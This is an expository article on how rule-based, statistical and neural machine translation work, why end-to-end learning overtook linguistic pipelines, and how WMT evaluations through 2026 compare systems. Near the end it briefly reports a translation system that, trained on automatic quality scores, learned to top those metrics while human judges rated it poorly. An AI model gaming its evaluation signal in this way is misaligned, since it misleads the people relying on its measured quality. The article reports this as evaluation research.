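# Neural and rule-based machine translation, and what correct output shows about internal mechanism

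## How rule-based and neural translation systems work

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text or speech from one human language into another. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation circulated a memorandum on the idea in 1949, and Georgetown University and IBM gave the first public demonstration in January 1954. It used 49 carefully selected Russian sentences, a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules (Hutchins, 1995, *Machine Translation*). For about the next thirty-five years, most systems were larger versions of this rule-based approach, in which people write dictionaries and grammar rules and a program applies them in a fixed sequence of stages. Statistical methods, which count patterns in existing translations, arrived around 1990 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Machine Translation*). Since the middle of the 2010s, the dominant method has been end-to-end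 neural translation, in which a single network learns the whole task from pairs of source and target sentences. Large language models (LLMs), which are networks trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, now translate as well.

A rule-based program and a neural network can translate the same German sentence into the same English one through very different processes. This makes translation a convenient test case for an old question about how much correct output reveals about the mechanism, meaning the internal states and steps that lead from input to output. Three inferences are easy to confuse here. The first is from performance on tested sentences to performance on all sentences, the second is from the input-output function to the algorithm that computes it, and the third is from the algorithm to understanding. Judging any of them requires some idea of how the two kinds of system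 work.

### A sentence in the rule-based pipeline

The German sentence *Ich habe der Frau das Buch gegeben* poses two problems for translation: ordering the words and working out who gave what to whom. Word for word, it reads "I have the woman the book given", but an English speaker would say "I have given the woman the book" or "I gave the woman the book". German puts the participle *gegeben* at the end and marks the woman as the receiver by the form of the article (*der*, where the subject form would be *die*).

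Apertium, a free platform that began in Spain in 2004, is a current example of the rule-based design. *Apertium* (Swanson, 2023) describes it as a chain of five to twelve modules. Each module reads and writes a stream of text in the same format, so a developer can replace one without changing the rest. *Recent advances in Apertium, a free/open-source rule-based machine translation platform* (Khanna, Washington and colleagues, 2021) sorts the modules into three groups: analysis of the source language, transfer, and generation of the target language. Between modules, each word is represented as a dictionary form with grammatical tags, so *cats* becomes "cat, noun, plural". The listings below, which spell out the tags, were written by hand as illustrations and are simplified in places.

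Morphological analysis comes first. The analyser looks up each word on its own and lists every reading that its dictionary allows:

```
Ich      ich: pronoun, 1st person singular, nominative
habe     haben: verb, present indicative, 1st person singular
         haben: verb, present subjunctive, 1st person singular
         haben: verb, present subjunctive, 3rd person singular
der      der: article, masculine singular, nominative
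         der: article, feminine singular, dative
         der: article, feminine singular, genitive
         der: article, plural, genitive
Frau     Frau: noun, feminine singular,
         nominative / accusative / dative / genitive
das      das: article, neuter singular, nominative / accusative
Buch     Buch: noun, neuter singular,
         nominative / accusative / dative
gegeben  geben: verb, past participle
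```

The system analyses each word separately at this stage, so *der* keeps four readings where a German speaker would notice only one. The three readings of *habe* match those listed for the parallel form *fange* ("catch") in the documentation of GiellaLT, an infrastructure for rule-based language technology. Multiplying the number of readings for each word gives 288 analyses of this seven-word sentence, even without the pronoun uses of *der* and *das*.

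Disambiguation cuts them down. A common tool is Constraint Grammar, a formalism in which linguists write rules that strike out readings in particular contexts; a statistical tagger may settle whatever remains. Here article and noun must agree, so the feminine singular *Frau* leaves only the dative and the genitive for *der Frau*. A genitive would need a noun in front of it to attach to, as in *das Buch der Frau* ("the woman's book"), and the sentence has none in that place. *Das Buch* could be nominative or accusative, but *ich* already fills the subject's role. *Ich* also fixes *habe* as first person, and a default preference for the indicative removes the last doubt:

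```
ich      pronoun, 1st person singular, nominative
haben    verb, present indicative, 1st person singular
der      article, feminine singular, dative
Frau     noun, feminine singular, dative
das      article, neuter singular, accusative
Buch     noun, neuter singular, accusative
geben    verb, past participle
```

Trosterud and Unhammer's *Evaluating North Sámi to Norwegian assimilation RBMT* includes real output from a rule-based system. In the Sámi sentence *Mus lea biebmu vuoššat* ("I have food to boil"), *biebmu* can be the noun "food" or the imperative "feed". A rule deletes the imperative reading, partly because there is no clause boundary or conjunction to its left. In news text, their analyser produced an average of 2.59 readings per known word, which the disambiguator reduced to about 1.04.

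Next a bilingual dictionary replaces each German dictionary form with an English one and carries the tags across. Often it offers several candidates. *Frau* can be "woman", "wife" or "Mrs", and a separate step, lexical selection, chooses by context. Swanson's example goes from English to Spanish: *power* normally becomes *poder*, but a rule with a higher weight makes it *energía* when the word before it is *wind*. A comparable rule for *Frau* might give "wife" after a possessive and "woman" otherwise. The result is a row of English words in German order, with German grammar still hanging on them:

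```
I        pronoun, 1st person singular, nominative
have     verb, present indicative, 1st person singular
the      article, singular, dative
woman    noun, singular, dative
the      article, singular, accusative
book     noun, singular, accusative
give     verb, past participle
```

Structural transfer rearranges this row and repairs the tags. In Apertium's standard arrangement one step groups neighbouring words into chunks, a second moves the chunks about, and a third prepares the stream for generation. "The woman" becomes one noun-phrase chunk and "the book" another. A rule for the German perfect matches the pattern auxiliary, noun phrase, noun phrase, participle, and puts the participle next to the auxiliary. English nouns do not show dative or accusative, so those tags can go, provided that the receiver stands before the thing given; word order now has to do the work that case did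 in German:

```
(I: subject)
(have: present, 1st person singular) (give: past participle)
(the woman: singular)
(the book: singular)
```

The generator then looks up the English form that fits each word's tags. "Give" with the past participle tag becomes "given", and the resulting sentence is "I have given the woman the book". A last module adjusts words to fit their neighbours, such as by changing "a" to "an" before a vowel.

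The translation is correct, but the rules are literal. If *gestern* ("yesterday") is added to the German sentence, the same rules produce "I have given the woman the book yesterday", where English requires the simple past. Someone has to notice the error and write another rule. The number of rules a language pair needs depends a good deal on how different the languages are. Trosterud and Unhammer used 157 rules for structural transfer from North Saami to Norwegian, which are unrelated. In *Machine translation with North Saami as a pivot language*, Antonsen, Gerstenberger and colleagues (2017) needed 108 rules from North Saami into Inari Saami, whose syntax is very similar, and 304 into South Saami, where the verb tends to come last.

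### Direct, transfer and interlingua designs

Apertium is a transfer system, one of three classical designs. The oldest design, the direct system, analyzes a sentence only as far as one particular language pair requires. *Machine Translation Engines* (1994) follows a line from a printer manual, *Drehen Sie den Knopf eine Position zurück*, through a direct system. The system looks up the words in a dictionary, does little or no parsing, applies German-to-English replacement rules, and finally adjusts the English word endings, producing "Turn back the button a position". Such a system has no independent grammar of English that could catch a bad result, and any structure that matches no rule passes through unchanged. Without a rule for the German perfect, it would produce "I have the woman the book given".

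A transfer system builds a structure for the source sentence, converts it into a structure for the target language, and generates the output from that. For the example sentence, the first structure might be a tree with *geben* at the top and *ich*, *der Frau* and *das Buch* below it as subject, indirect object and direct object. An interlingua system carries the analysis further, to a representation of meaning that belongs to no particular language. That representation might be GIVE (giver: speaker; receiver: woman; thing: book; time: past). Separate programs could then generate English, Japanese or any other language from it.

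These options are usually drawn as the Vauquois triangle, named after Bernard Vauquois, whom Boitet (1988) ranks among the foremost researchers in the field from 1960 until his death in 1985. The source text is at the bottom left corner and the target text at the bottom right. Moving up the left side represents deeper analysis, moving down the right side represents generation, and a horizontal line between the two sides represents the transfer still needed at that depth. The line is longest at the base, which represents direct systems, because almost all the knowledge in such a system concerns one pair of languages. It gets shorter higher up and disappears at the apex, which represents the interlingua. Kay, in *Translation*, gives a short German sentence that shows how deeper analysis can help. *Hans schwimmt gern* means "Hans likes swimming". The German adverb *gern* corresponds to the English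 verb "likes", so the two sentences differ in words and syntax and match only in meaning.

Hutchins gives the economic argument for the apex. Translating directly among n languages takes n(n−1) systems, one for each ordered pair, but translating through an interlingua takes only 2n programs, one into it and one out of it for each language. With 24 languages, that is 552 systems against 48 programs. The drawback is that the analysis must resolve every ambiguity that any target language could expose. Jurafsky and Martin point out that English "wall" is *Wand* in German if the wall is inside a building and *Mauer* if it is outside, and that Mandarin has different words for an older and a younger brother. An interlingua system that serves German and Mandarin has to make these distinctions even when it is translating English into French.

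Phrase-based translation, the dominant statistical method of the 2000s, came between written grammars and neural networks. It learns from a large collection of sentences with human translations, such as the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament in English and French. A program aligns the words within each pair and then collects short word sequences that regularly correspond. Its table might list *der Frau* with "the woman" and "to the woman", each with a probability calculated from the counts. A "phrase" here is any short run of words, not necessarily a grammatical unit. To translate, the system pieces together many candidate sentences from the table and searches for the most likely one, which Way's *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation* describes as the method's goal. The score combines the phrase probabilities with those of a language model, a separate component that estimates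 how probable each candidate is as an English sentence.

### The same sentence in an encoder-decoder network

A neural translator consists of an architecture, which people designed, and a very large set of numbers, the weights, which come out of training. It has no entry for *Frau* and no rule for the perfect. Unlike statistical systems, it also works without explicit alignments between words (University of Toronto lecture slides, 2026). Jurafsky and Martin describe the encoder-decoder transformer as the standard architecture. The encoder processes the German, and the decoder produces the English one piece at a time.

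A neural system first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters. They come from a fixed vocabulary that both languages share, commonly of 8,000 to 32,000 items. An algorithm builds this vocabulary from statistics of the training text, without information about stems or prefixes. Google's 2016 system split "feud" into "fe" and "ud". In the specimen sentence, a common word like *habe* would probably stay whole, while the system might split *gegeben* after its prefix, into *ge* and *geben*, or elsewhere, into *gege* and *ben*.

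The system then replaces each token with a vector, typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, from a table that is part of the weights. At this point *der* has the same vector in every sentence, apart from a signal for its position. The encoder is a stack of blocks, and each block recomputes every token's vector from all the vectors in the sentence. After a few blocks, the vector for *der* can depend on the *Frau* beside it and on the *gegeben* at the far end of the sentence. The encoder outputs one final vector for each source token, h₁, …, hₙ.

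Attention does the mixing. The network multiplies its vectors by three learned weight matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V, and then computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of query and key. Dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key vector, keeps the scores from growing with vector size. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total for its row, giving positive weights that sum to one. Multiplying these weights by V gives a weighted average of the value vectors for each query. In the encoder, the queries, keys and values all come from the German sentence. The decoder applies the same kind of attention to the English tokens already written. It also uses cross-attention, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's output.

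Suppose that the decoder has written "I have", and count each of the seven German words as one token. If the scaled score for *gegeben* is 2 and the score for each of the other six words is 0, then *gegeben* gets a weight of e²/(e² + 6), about 0.55, and the others get about 0.07 each. More than half of the weighted average then comes from the last word of the German sentence, and "given" can follow "have" although four words separate *habe* from *gegeben*. No separate reordering step has taken place. (The scores are invented, and a real network runs many such computations side by side in every layer.)

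Earlier networks lacked this link. In the design that Sutskever and colleagues published in 2014, the decoder received a single vector for the entire source sentence. The University of Notre Dame's *Machine Translation* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Ray Mooney's objection that you cannot cram a whole sentence's meaning into one vector. Bahdanau and colleagues added attention in 2015. *Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing* explains that attention gives the decoder a different encoding of the source for each word it produces. The transformer followed in 2017.

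At each step the decoder's final vector passes through one more matrix and a softmax, which yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system chooses a token, appends it to the output and repeats the computation until an end-of-sentence marker comes up. The probability of a whole translation y = y₁ … yₘ, given the source sentence x, is therefore a product over target tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

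Choosing the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most likely sentence. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin, the first token is "yes" with probability 0.5 or "ok" with probability 0.4. The best continuation after "yes" has probability 0.4, so the two tokens together have probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, while "ok" followed by "ok" has probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Translation systems therefore generally use beam search, which keeps several partial translations, usually five to ten, and compares them as they grow.

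Training adjusts the weights, written θ, so as to make human translations probable. For each pair of sentences the loss is the negative logarithm of the product above, which turns it into a sum:

L(θ) = −∑ₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x; θ)

If the human translation is "I gave the woman the book" and the network assigns "gave" a probability of 0.6 after "I", that word adds 0.51 to the loss (in natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.05, it would add 3.0. During training, the decoder always receives the correct earlier words, even if it would have produced different ones. An optimiser calculates how the loss varies with each weight, then adjusts all the weights in the encoder and decoder slightly to lower it. It repeats this over a very large number of sentence pairs. This joint adjustment is called "end-to-end" training. The loss has no term for case, word order or recognising the receiver.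 Training aims at one particular translation, as another lecture from the University of Toronto (2026) specifies, so the loss does not measure correctness as such. Any probability the network gives to "have" after "I" counts against it here, although "I have given the woman the book" is also a good translation.

An LLM usually has no separate encoder and no cross-attention. One stack of blocks processes a single string, which might contain an instruction to translate, the German sentence and the English so far, and self-attention connects all of it. The Notre Dame notes describe the basic method, which uses a language model over strings that consist of a source sentence f, a separator and a translation e. For a given f, the method chooses the e that makes the whole string most probable. This is the same e that maximizes p(e | f), because the probability of the first part of the string does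 not depend on e. The larger difference is in the training data. The loss has the same form, but an LLM's training text is mostly ordinary writing on all sorts of subjects, and only some of it consists of translations. The same weights can also be used for many other tasks.

### What "opaque" means

Jurafsky and Martin suggest viewing the encoder-decoder as an interlingual design, with attention adding elements of the direct and transfer approaches. This is a fair description of the architecture. But nobody specified what the vectors between the encoder and decoder should contain, so experiments are needed to determine whether they represent meaning independently of any language.

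A neural translator is opaque because it lacks this specification. A system is opaque, in the sense used here, when all its parts can be read as numbers but are not labelled with what they do. Anyone who has the weights can print every one of them, along with every vector computed while the system translates the sentence about the woman and the book. Some companies keep their weights secret, but their systems would still be opaque in this sense if the weights were published.

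After disambiguation, the rule-based pipeline has a tag marking *der Frau* as dative, and a developer who sees a bad translation can stop the program at that point and check the tag. If a neural network reliably gets the receiver right, something in its numbers presumably differs between *der Frau* and *die Frau*. But no column of numbers is labelled "case", and no layer is marked as the place where disambiguation ends. The names that parts of a network do have, such as "encoder" or "cross-attention", describe arithmetic and connections, not linguistic jobs. *Machine Translation* (2026), an encyclopedia article, describes the field as gaining ever more fluent output while losing "detailed insight in the linguistic processes involved". Opacity in this sense means that a network starts without linguistic labels, whether or not researchers can work them out afterwards.

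Labels don't make a system predictable either. Makoto Nagao, who proposed translating by stored examples in 1984, told Way that rule-based systems were difficult to improve because nobody could be confident which grammar rules to change, or how, to handle a particular expression. *Machine Translation Engines* says direct systems are hard to understand in practice because so many rules interact in so many ways. Khanna and colleagues give a small example. The Spanish *Encontré el pastel muy bueno* can mean "I found the cake very good" or "I found the very good cake", and different sets of transfer rules fit the two readings. By default, Apertium works from left to right and applies the longest match, so whether a noun-phrase rule runs on a given sentence depends on what other rules exist. GiellaLT's documentation reproduces a compiler warning that rule 80 blocks every path to rule 125. Both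 rules match exactly the same pattern, so rule 125 will never apply.

*The Effect of Adding Rules into the Rule-based MT System* (Jiang and Haifeng, 2005) reports a positive linear relationship between the number of rules in one system and its translation quality. Even when average quality rises steadily, though, the effect of a new rule on a particular sentence can be unpredictable. Developers of a large rule base may have to run it to learn what it will do, as developers of a neural network must, but they can then look up which rule applied and what it was for.

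## Why end-to-end learning overtook the linguistic pipeline

Machine translation moved from written grammars to phrase-based systems, and then to neural networks. Google Translate relied mostly on Systran, a commercial rule-based system, until 2007. Google then switched to its own phrase-based system, and in 2016 it began switching to a neural network, starting with Chinese to English in September and adding eight languages to and from English in November. Networks may have outperformed phrase tables for different reasons than either outperformed grammars. Most of the controlled experiments concern the change from phrase-based to neural systems.

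Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, reported that the new system reduced translation errors by about 60% on average. They based this figure on quality ratings, not error counts. Bilingual raters scored translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the phrase-based system averaged 3.694, the neural system 4.263 and human translators 4.636, so the neural system closed 60% of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators. The sentences were fairly simple and presented without surrounding text. Even with those limits, the improvement was unusually large for a mature product.

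### BLEU and the systems it undervalued

Much of the remaining evidence comes as BLEU scores. BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *BLEU* (2002), measures the overlap of words between a system's output and a human reference translation:

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, counting each sequence at most as many times as it appears in the reference. BP penalizes output that is too short. It is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference length and c the output length. Researchers compute the score over a whole test set and usually multiply it by 100.

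The score can rate a wrong translation as high as a correct one, or higher. Suppose the reference is "I gave the woman the book" and a rule-based system produces "I have given the woman the book". Five of its seven words match, as do three of six word pairs, two of five triples and one of four quadruples, giving a score of 43. "I have the woman the book given", which keeps the German word order, has the same matches and also scores 43. "I gave the woman the door", which gets the object wrong, scores 76.

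Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn made this case in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006). They showed that the matching sequences in an output can usually be reordered in many ways without lowering its BLEU score. They also gave two cases in which BLEU scores differed from human judgments. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation, the entry that judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had helped edit its output. The second case bears on the first takeover. They compared Systran with two statistical systems trained on proceedings of the European Parliament, and judges rated Systran's fluency and accuracy far above what its BLEU score implied.

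The likely reason is that a system trained on parliamentary translations learns the wording parliamentary translators use, and other parliamentary translators wrote the references. Systran took its words from a dictionary, so its choices could easily be correct but differ from the references. Some of the lead that statistical systems held over rule-based ones in the 2000s was therefore an artefact of the measurement, though it is hard to say how much. Rule-based systems could still do well when people checked specific points of grammar. In a 2017 comparison of that kind, one matched Google's neural system.

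BLEU comparisons are fairer between two systems that learned from the same translations. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces figures from the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) on how well automatic scores agree with human judgments. For ranking whole systems, agreement was 0.924 for the best LLM judge, 0.885 for a variant of BLEU, and 0.862 for COMET22, a neural metric. On individual passages, BLEU did much worse, at 0.566 against 0.736 for the same LLM judge. Differences in BLEU between neural and phrase-based systems are thus reasonable evidence if they are large and cover many sentences.

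### Errors and early decisions in a chain of stages

The best-known argument against the pipeline is arithmetical. If five stages each handle 95% of sentences correctly, and their errors are independent, the share of sentences that survive all five is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

An Apertium chain can have twelve modules. Even if each module handled 95% of sentences correctly, and errors were independent, only about 54% of sentences would pass through all twelve without an error.

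The calculation relies heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Some mistakes do no harm. If the tagger labels *das Buch* nominative instead of accusative, the English is still "the book". Others cluster in the same difficult sentences, which leaves more of the easy ones free of errors. A neural decoder also works as a chain, since it chooses each token based on those already written. If it got each token right 99% of the time, independently, a 25-token sentence would come out perfect only 78% of the time, so the calculation alone does not favour neural networks.

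A better argument concerns what passes between stages. Once a disambiguator has deleted the dative reading of *der Frau*, no later module can bring it back, even if every translation that the remaining reading allows is absurd. Suppose a sentence has three possible analyses, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The first calls for translation A, and the other two both call for translation B. A pipeline that commits to the likeliest analysis will choose A, which is right 40% of the time. A system that keeps all the analyses a in play can add them up,

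p(y | x) = ∑ₐ p(a | x) · p(y | a, x)

and will choose B, which is right 60% of the time. An encoder does not literally compute this sum. It passes on vectors, though, and nothing forces a vector to settle the case of *der Frau* before the decoder starts work.

In *Forest-Based Translation* (2008), Mi, Huang and Liu tested how much committing to one parse early harms translation. Their Chinese–English system used no neural network. It translated from parse trees, and normally received only the single best parse of each sentence. When they gave it a "forest", a compact structure holding a huge number of alternative parses, its score rose by 1.7 BLEU points. Giving it the thirty best parses produced about half that gain. The grammar and translation method stayed the same, so the improvement came from postponing the choice of parse.

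The same problem arises today in speech translation, because a speech recogniser often transcribes the audio before translation begins. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, found speech the hardest kind of material overall and thought recognition errors were the likely cause. The best English-to-Estonian system scored 71.0 out of 100 on speech and 83.0 on news. But the best Czech-to-German system scored slightly higher on speech (90.4) than on news (88.8), so the intermediate transcript is not always the main limit on quality.

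*Cascade versus Direct Speech Translation* (Bentivogli, Cettolo et al., 2021) compared two-stage systems, which transcribe speech and then translate the transcript, with single networks that go straight from audio to foreign text. It tested translation from English into German, Italian and Spanish, using corrections by professional translators. The two designs performed about equally well, and people could not reliably tell their output apart and did not consistently prefer either. If compounding errors were decisive, the single networks should have done better. The two-stage systems may have made up for their errors with better training, since recordings with transcripts and texts with translations are both far more plentiful than recordings with translations, but that would mean the quality of each stage matters more than the number of stages.

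### What rule writers could not supply

The work of writing rules matters more for the first takeover. *Precision over Scale* (2026) describes an Apertium system for Polish and Silesian, two closely related languages. It has 31,757 word pairs and 2,349 grammatical rules, which its developers derived from dictionaries, some more than a century old, and from theses and articles on Silesian vocabulary. Less similar languages would need even more work. A statistical or neural system needs a large collection of translated text, which also takes human labour, but parliaments, publishers and companies had already paid for most of that labour for their own reasons. The same training program can then be used for the next language pair.

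Rules also have exceptions, which have exceptions of their own. Developers can keep improving a grammar by adding rules for them, as Jiang and Haifeng's steady gains from added rules suggest. But those improvements depended on skilled people working on one construction at a time, while statistical systems improved whenever someone collected more text.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician who had been the first full-time researcher in machine translation, raised a different objection in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). He argued that some necessary knowledge could not be put into rules at all, regardless of cost. In his example, a boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." The word "pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, so a translator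 into German has to choose between *Stift* and *Laufstall*. Readers choose the enclosure without noticing, because they know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen.

No grammar contains that fact. Both meanings are nouns, and the sentence has the same structure with either. Bar-Hillel also considered a shortcut, a program that picks a meaning from the words nearby. A rule might choose *Laufstall* whenever "toy" occurs within ten words of "pen". The rule would get John's case right but "He opened his toy box. The pen was in the box" wrong. The remaining option is to give the machine the facts themselves, but Bar-Hillel called equipping it with a universal encyclopaedia "utterly chimerical". People know too many facts to list, and they can work out new ones when a sentence requires them.

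Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible in principle, and that no imaginable program could determine the meaning of "pen" in "The box was in the pen." His criticism of rule writing has held up well, but his prediction left out the possibility that a system might get a similar effect from text, without anyone stating the facts. A large enough training corpus will contain many sentences about what people keep in pens and what they put in boxes, and those sentences can shift a network's probabilities towards *Laufstall* (playpen). A correct translation of Bar-Hillel's sentence would still leave open whether this amounts to knowledge of relative size.

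One example also cannot show how often the problem comes up. If only one sentence in a thousand required such knowledge, a grammar could translate very well without it. Bar-Hillel described the kind of knowledge that translation sometimes needs, but he did not count how often such cases occur.

### Joint training, shared vectors and the whole sentence

Phrase-based systems already learned from text, so something else must explain why neural systems overtook them. Three features of neural systems are candidates, but their effects are hard to separate because the features arrived at about the same time.

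Joint training adjusts the encoder only through its effect on the final translation. If h stands for the encoder's output, the chain rule gives the adjustment to its weights as

∂L/∂θ_enc = ∂L/∂h · ∂h/∂θ_enc

where L is the loss on the English words. In a pipeline, by contrast, the developer of a tagger works to raise the accuracy of the tags, and may spend months correcting distinctions that make no difference in English. Phrase-based systems had a milder form of the same trouble. Their developers estimated word alignments, phrase probabilities and a language model separately, and tuned only a modest set of weights on translation quality. The account is persuasive, but hardly any experiment changes joint training and keeps everything else fixed. The speech comparison comes close, and there it brought no clear advantage.

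Shared representations also help a neural network generalize between similar words. A phrase table treats *Frau* and *Dame* ("lady") as unrelated symbols, so even many examples of *der Frau das Buch* don't help it translate *der Dame das Buch*. In a network, words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors during training. Later layers compute smooth functions of those vectors, so what the network learns from sentences about a *Frau* partly carries over to sentences about a *Dame*.

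Devlin, Zbib and colleagues improved translation without end-to-end training by adding one neural component to a statistical system, in *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014). The component predicted each English word from the three before it and a window of eleven Arabic words. It raised the score by 3.0 BLEU points over a strong system that already had a neural language model, and by 6.3 over a simpler one. Vectors and a wider context were clearly useful inside the old architecture, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

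The evidence that context helped is clearer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, 2015) compared a network whose attention mechanism let the decoder consult every source word with an otherwise similar network that compressed the sentence into one vector. Both were trained to translate English into French on the same sentences of up to fifty words. The network without attention scored 17.82 BLEU and the one with attention 26.75. Both networks used end-to-end training and word vectors, so neither technique can account for the difference. End-to-end training produced a poor translator when the decoder lacked good access to the source sentence. The network with attention still scored well below the phrase-based system Moses, at 33.30, partly because the network's vocabulary left out rare words.

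The best early account of what networks got right comes from Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues (2016), in *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality*. They took four systems from a 2015 competition in translating TED talks from English into German, one neural and three phrase-based or related. Professional translators had corrected the output on 600 sentences, so the researchers could count the edits each system needed and sort its errors by type. Compared with the best competitor, the neural system:

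| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Overall correction effort | −26% |
| Errors in word choice | −17% |
| Errors in word endings | −19% |
| Errors in word order | −50% |
| Errors in placing verbs | −70% |

For each error type, the comparison is with the competitor that made the fewest errors of that type. The network gained most in verb placement, which was one of the weak points of phrase-based systems. To translate "I have given the woman the book" into German, a system has to move "given" past four words to the end of the sentence, but phrase-based systems worked with short sequences and usually limited how far a phrase could move. Whole-sentence context explains this gain far better than similar word vectors, which should have mainly improved word choice.

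Still, this was one neural system, one language pair and one kind of speech, and the entries differed in more than their architecture. The neural system led at every sentence length, but its quality fell faster as sentences grew longer. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) found that their neural system fell behind a phrase-based system on sentences longer than about sixty words, where its output tended to be too short. The networks of that time had access to the whole sentence but did not always make good use of it.

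### Data and computing

Researchers proposed translating with a single trained network long before it worked well. In 1997, *Recursive Hetero-Associative Memories for Translation*, by Forcada and Ñeco, described a design that encoded a sentence into a vector and decoded it into another language, but they could try it only on very small tasks. Mikel Forcada later helped found Apertium, a rule-based system, which suggests that rules were the more practical approach in 2004. Even in 2016, Google's network took about six days to train for English–French on 96 graphics processors.

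Koehn and Knowles measured how the amount of training data affects translation quality. They trained neural and phrase-based English-to-Spanish systems on subsets of one collection, doubling the size each time from 0.4 million to 385.7 million English words. On the smallest subset, the neural system scored a useless 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based system scored 16.4. At 24.1 million words, the neural system was ahead, 25.7 to 24.7. On the full collection, it scored 31.1, beating both the ordinary phrase-based system and one with a very large extra language model, which scored 30.4.

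Only the amount of text changed along each curve, so this is about as direct as a test of this subject can be. It also shows that neither method is better in general. A developer with a million words of translations in 2005 would have been right to reject a neural system of this kind.

This crossing point applied only to the systems of 2017, however. Sennrich and Zhang reported in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019) that networks like Koehn and Knowles's did badly on small collections partly because their settings suited large ones. With a smaller vocabulary and other adjustments, their own German–English network outperformed a phrase-based system with only about 100,000 words of training text. Phrase-based translation can still do better on small collections. *Machine Translation between English and Syriac* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison on the Aramaic and Hebrew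 Bible in which phrase-based translation scored 44.3 BLEU and neural translation 35.8.

### Adding grammar to neural systems

If neural networks overtook the pipeline because they did without linguistic analysis, adding it to them should have been useless or harmful. Two groups tried adding it around the time Google switched to neural translation.

Sennrich and Haddow (2016), in *Linguistic Input Features Improve Neural Machine Translation*, added linguistic information to the source text by giving each token extra vectors for its dictionary form, part of speech, grammatical endings and role in the sentence. For example, the English word "close" is *schließen* in German as a verb and *nah* as an adjective, and the part-of-speech tag distinguishes the two. Scores rose by 1.5 BLEU points from German to English, 0.6 from English to German and 1.0 from English to Romanian. For German, the source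 language with the largest gain, the analyses came from a parser built around a hand-written grammar.

Aharoni and Goldberg put the grammar on the target side in *Towards String-to-Tree Neural Machine Translation* (2017). They trained a network to translate German into English sentences with their phrase structure written out in brackets, along these lines:

```
(S (NP I) (VP gave (NP the woman) (NP the book)))
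```

Deleting the brackets from the output leaves the translation. A network trained to produce the brackets scored a little under one BLEU point higher on the 2016 test set than one trained on the same data without them, but gained almost nothing on the 2015 set. It also reordered words more, and the evaluators in a small human evaluation preferred its output.

These gains are small compared with the nine points that attention brought, but they show that networks trained on those amounts of text had not extracted all the useful information that grammatical categories provide. The plain networks may already have learned some grammar, since labels can improve a skill that a network partly has. The results also don't show that the labels would still help a much larger system. Most entrants at WMT25 used LLMs, usually by training them further for translation.

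### The record from 2024 to 2026

WMT has compared translation systems every year since 2006, and in its recent results the lead has changed again, from dedicated neural translators to LLMs. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) found that the best system overall was an LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which won in nine language pairs. They wrote in their subtitle that the LLM era had arrived but machine translation was not yet solved.

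In 2025 the organisers looked at 60 systems and had people judge translations in 16 language pairs. They used the judgments to group systems into reliably distinguishable clusters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose LLM, was in the top cluster for 14 of the 16 pairs, and in ten of those it equalled or beat the human reference translation. The human translations reached the top cluster in only six of the 15 pairs that had them. Kocmi and colleagues warn that these translations were done by professionals but not checked as published or sworn translations are, and that the judges' taste may have affected the results.

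The averages combine very different results across languages. The human translation into Icelandic scored 87.5, Gemini 77.6 and the next system 68.3. Gemini came first in translation into Maasai, a language of Kenya with little written text, with 9.8 points out of 100, and the human reference scored 9.6. The organisers considered the machine output largely unusable.

Automatic scores were misleading again in 2025, this time in favour of a different kind of system. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a specialised system, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one, but did considerably worse with human judges. Its developers had used automatic quality scores as a training signal, so it had learned to score well on them. It topped the automatic ranking for translation into Egyptian Arabic, but the judges gave it 3.2 points, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Systems often wrote Modern Standard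 Arabic when the task called for the Egyptian variety, a mistake that such metrics tend not to penalise. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case: among several candidate translations of an English dialogue into Kazakh, the one that scored best on all three metrics was in fluent Russian.

WMT (2026) planned to have people judge nearly every 2026 entry and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. Other groups' automatic evaluations of the same material broadly agree with each other. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) ranked the entries in 21 language pairs with their own metric. GPT-5.5 and two entries called Wayfinder and Lumen were consistently near the top, and small open models were near the bottom. Machine output that people had corrected did best, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations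 that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. Kim, Park and Kim leave open whether the corrected versions were better or merely suited the metric.

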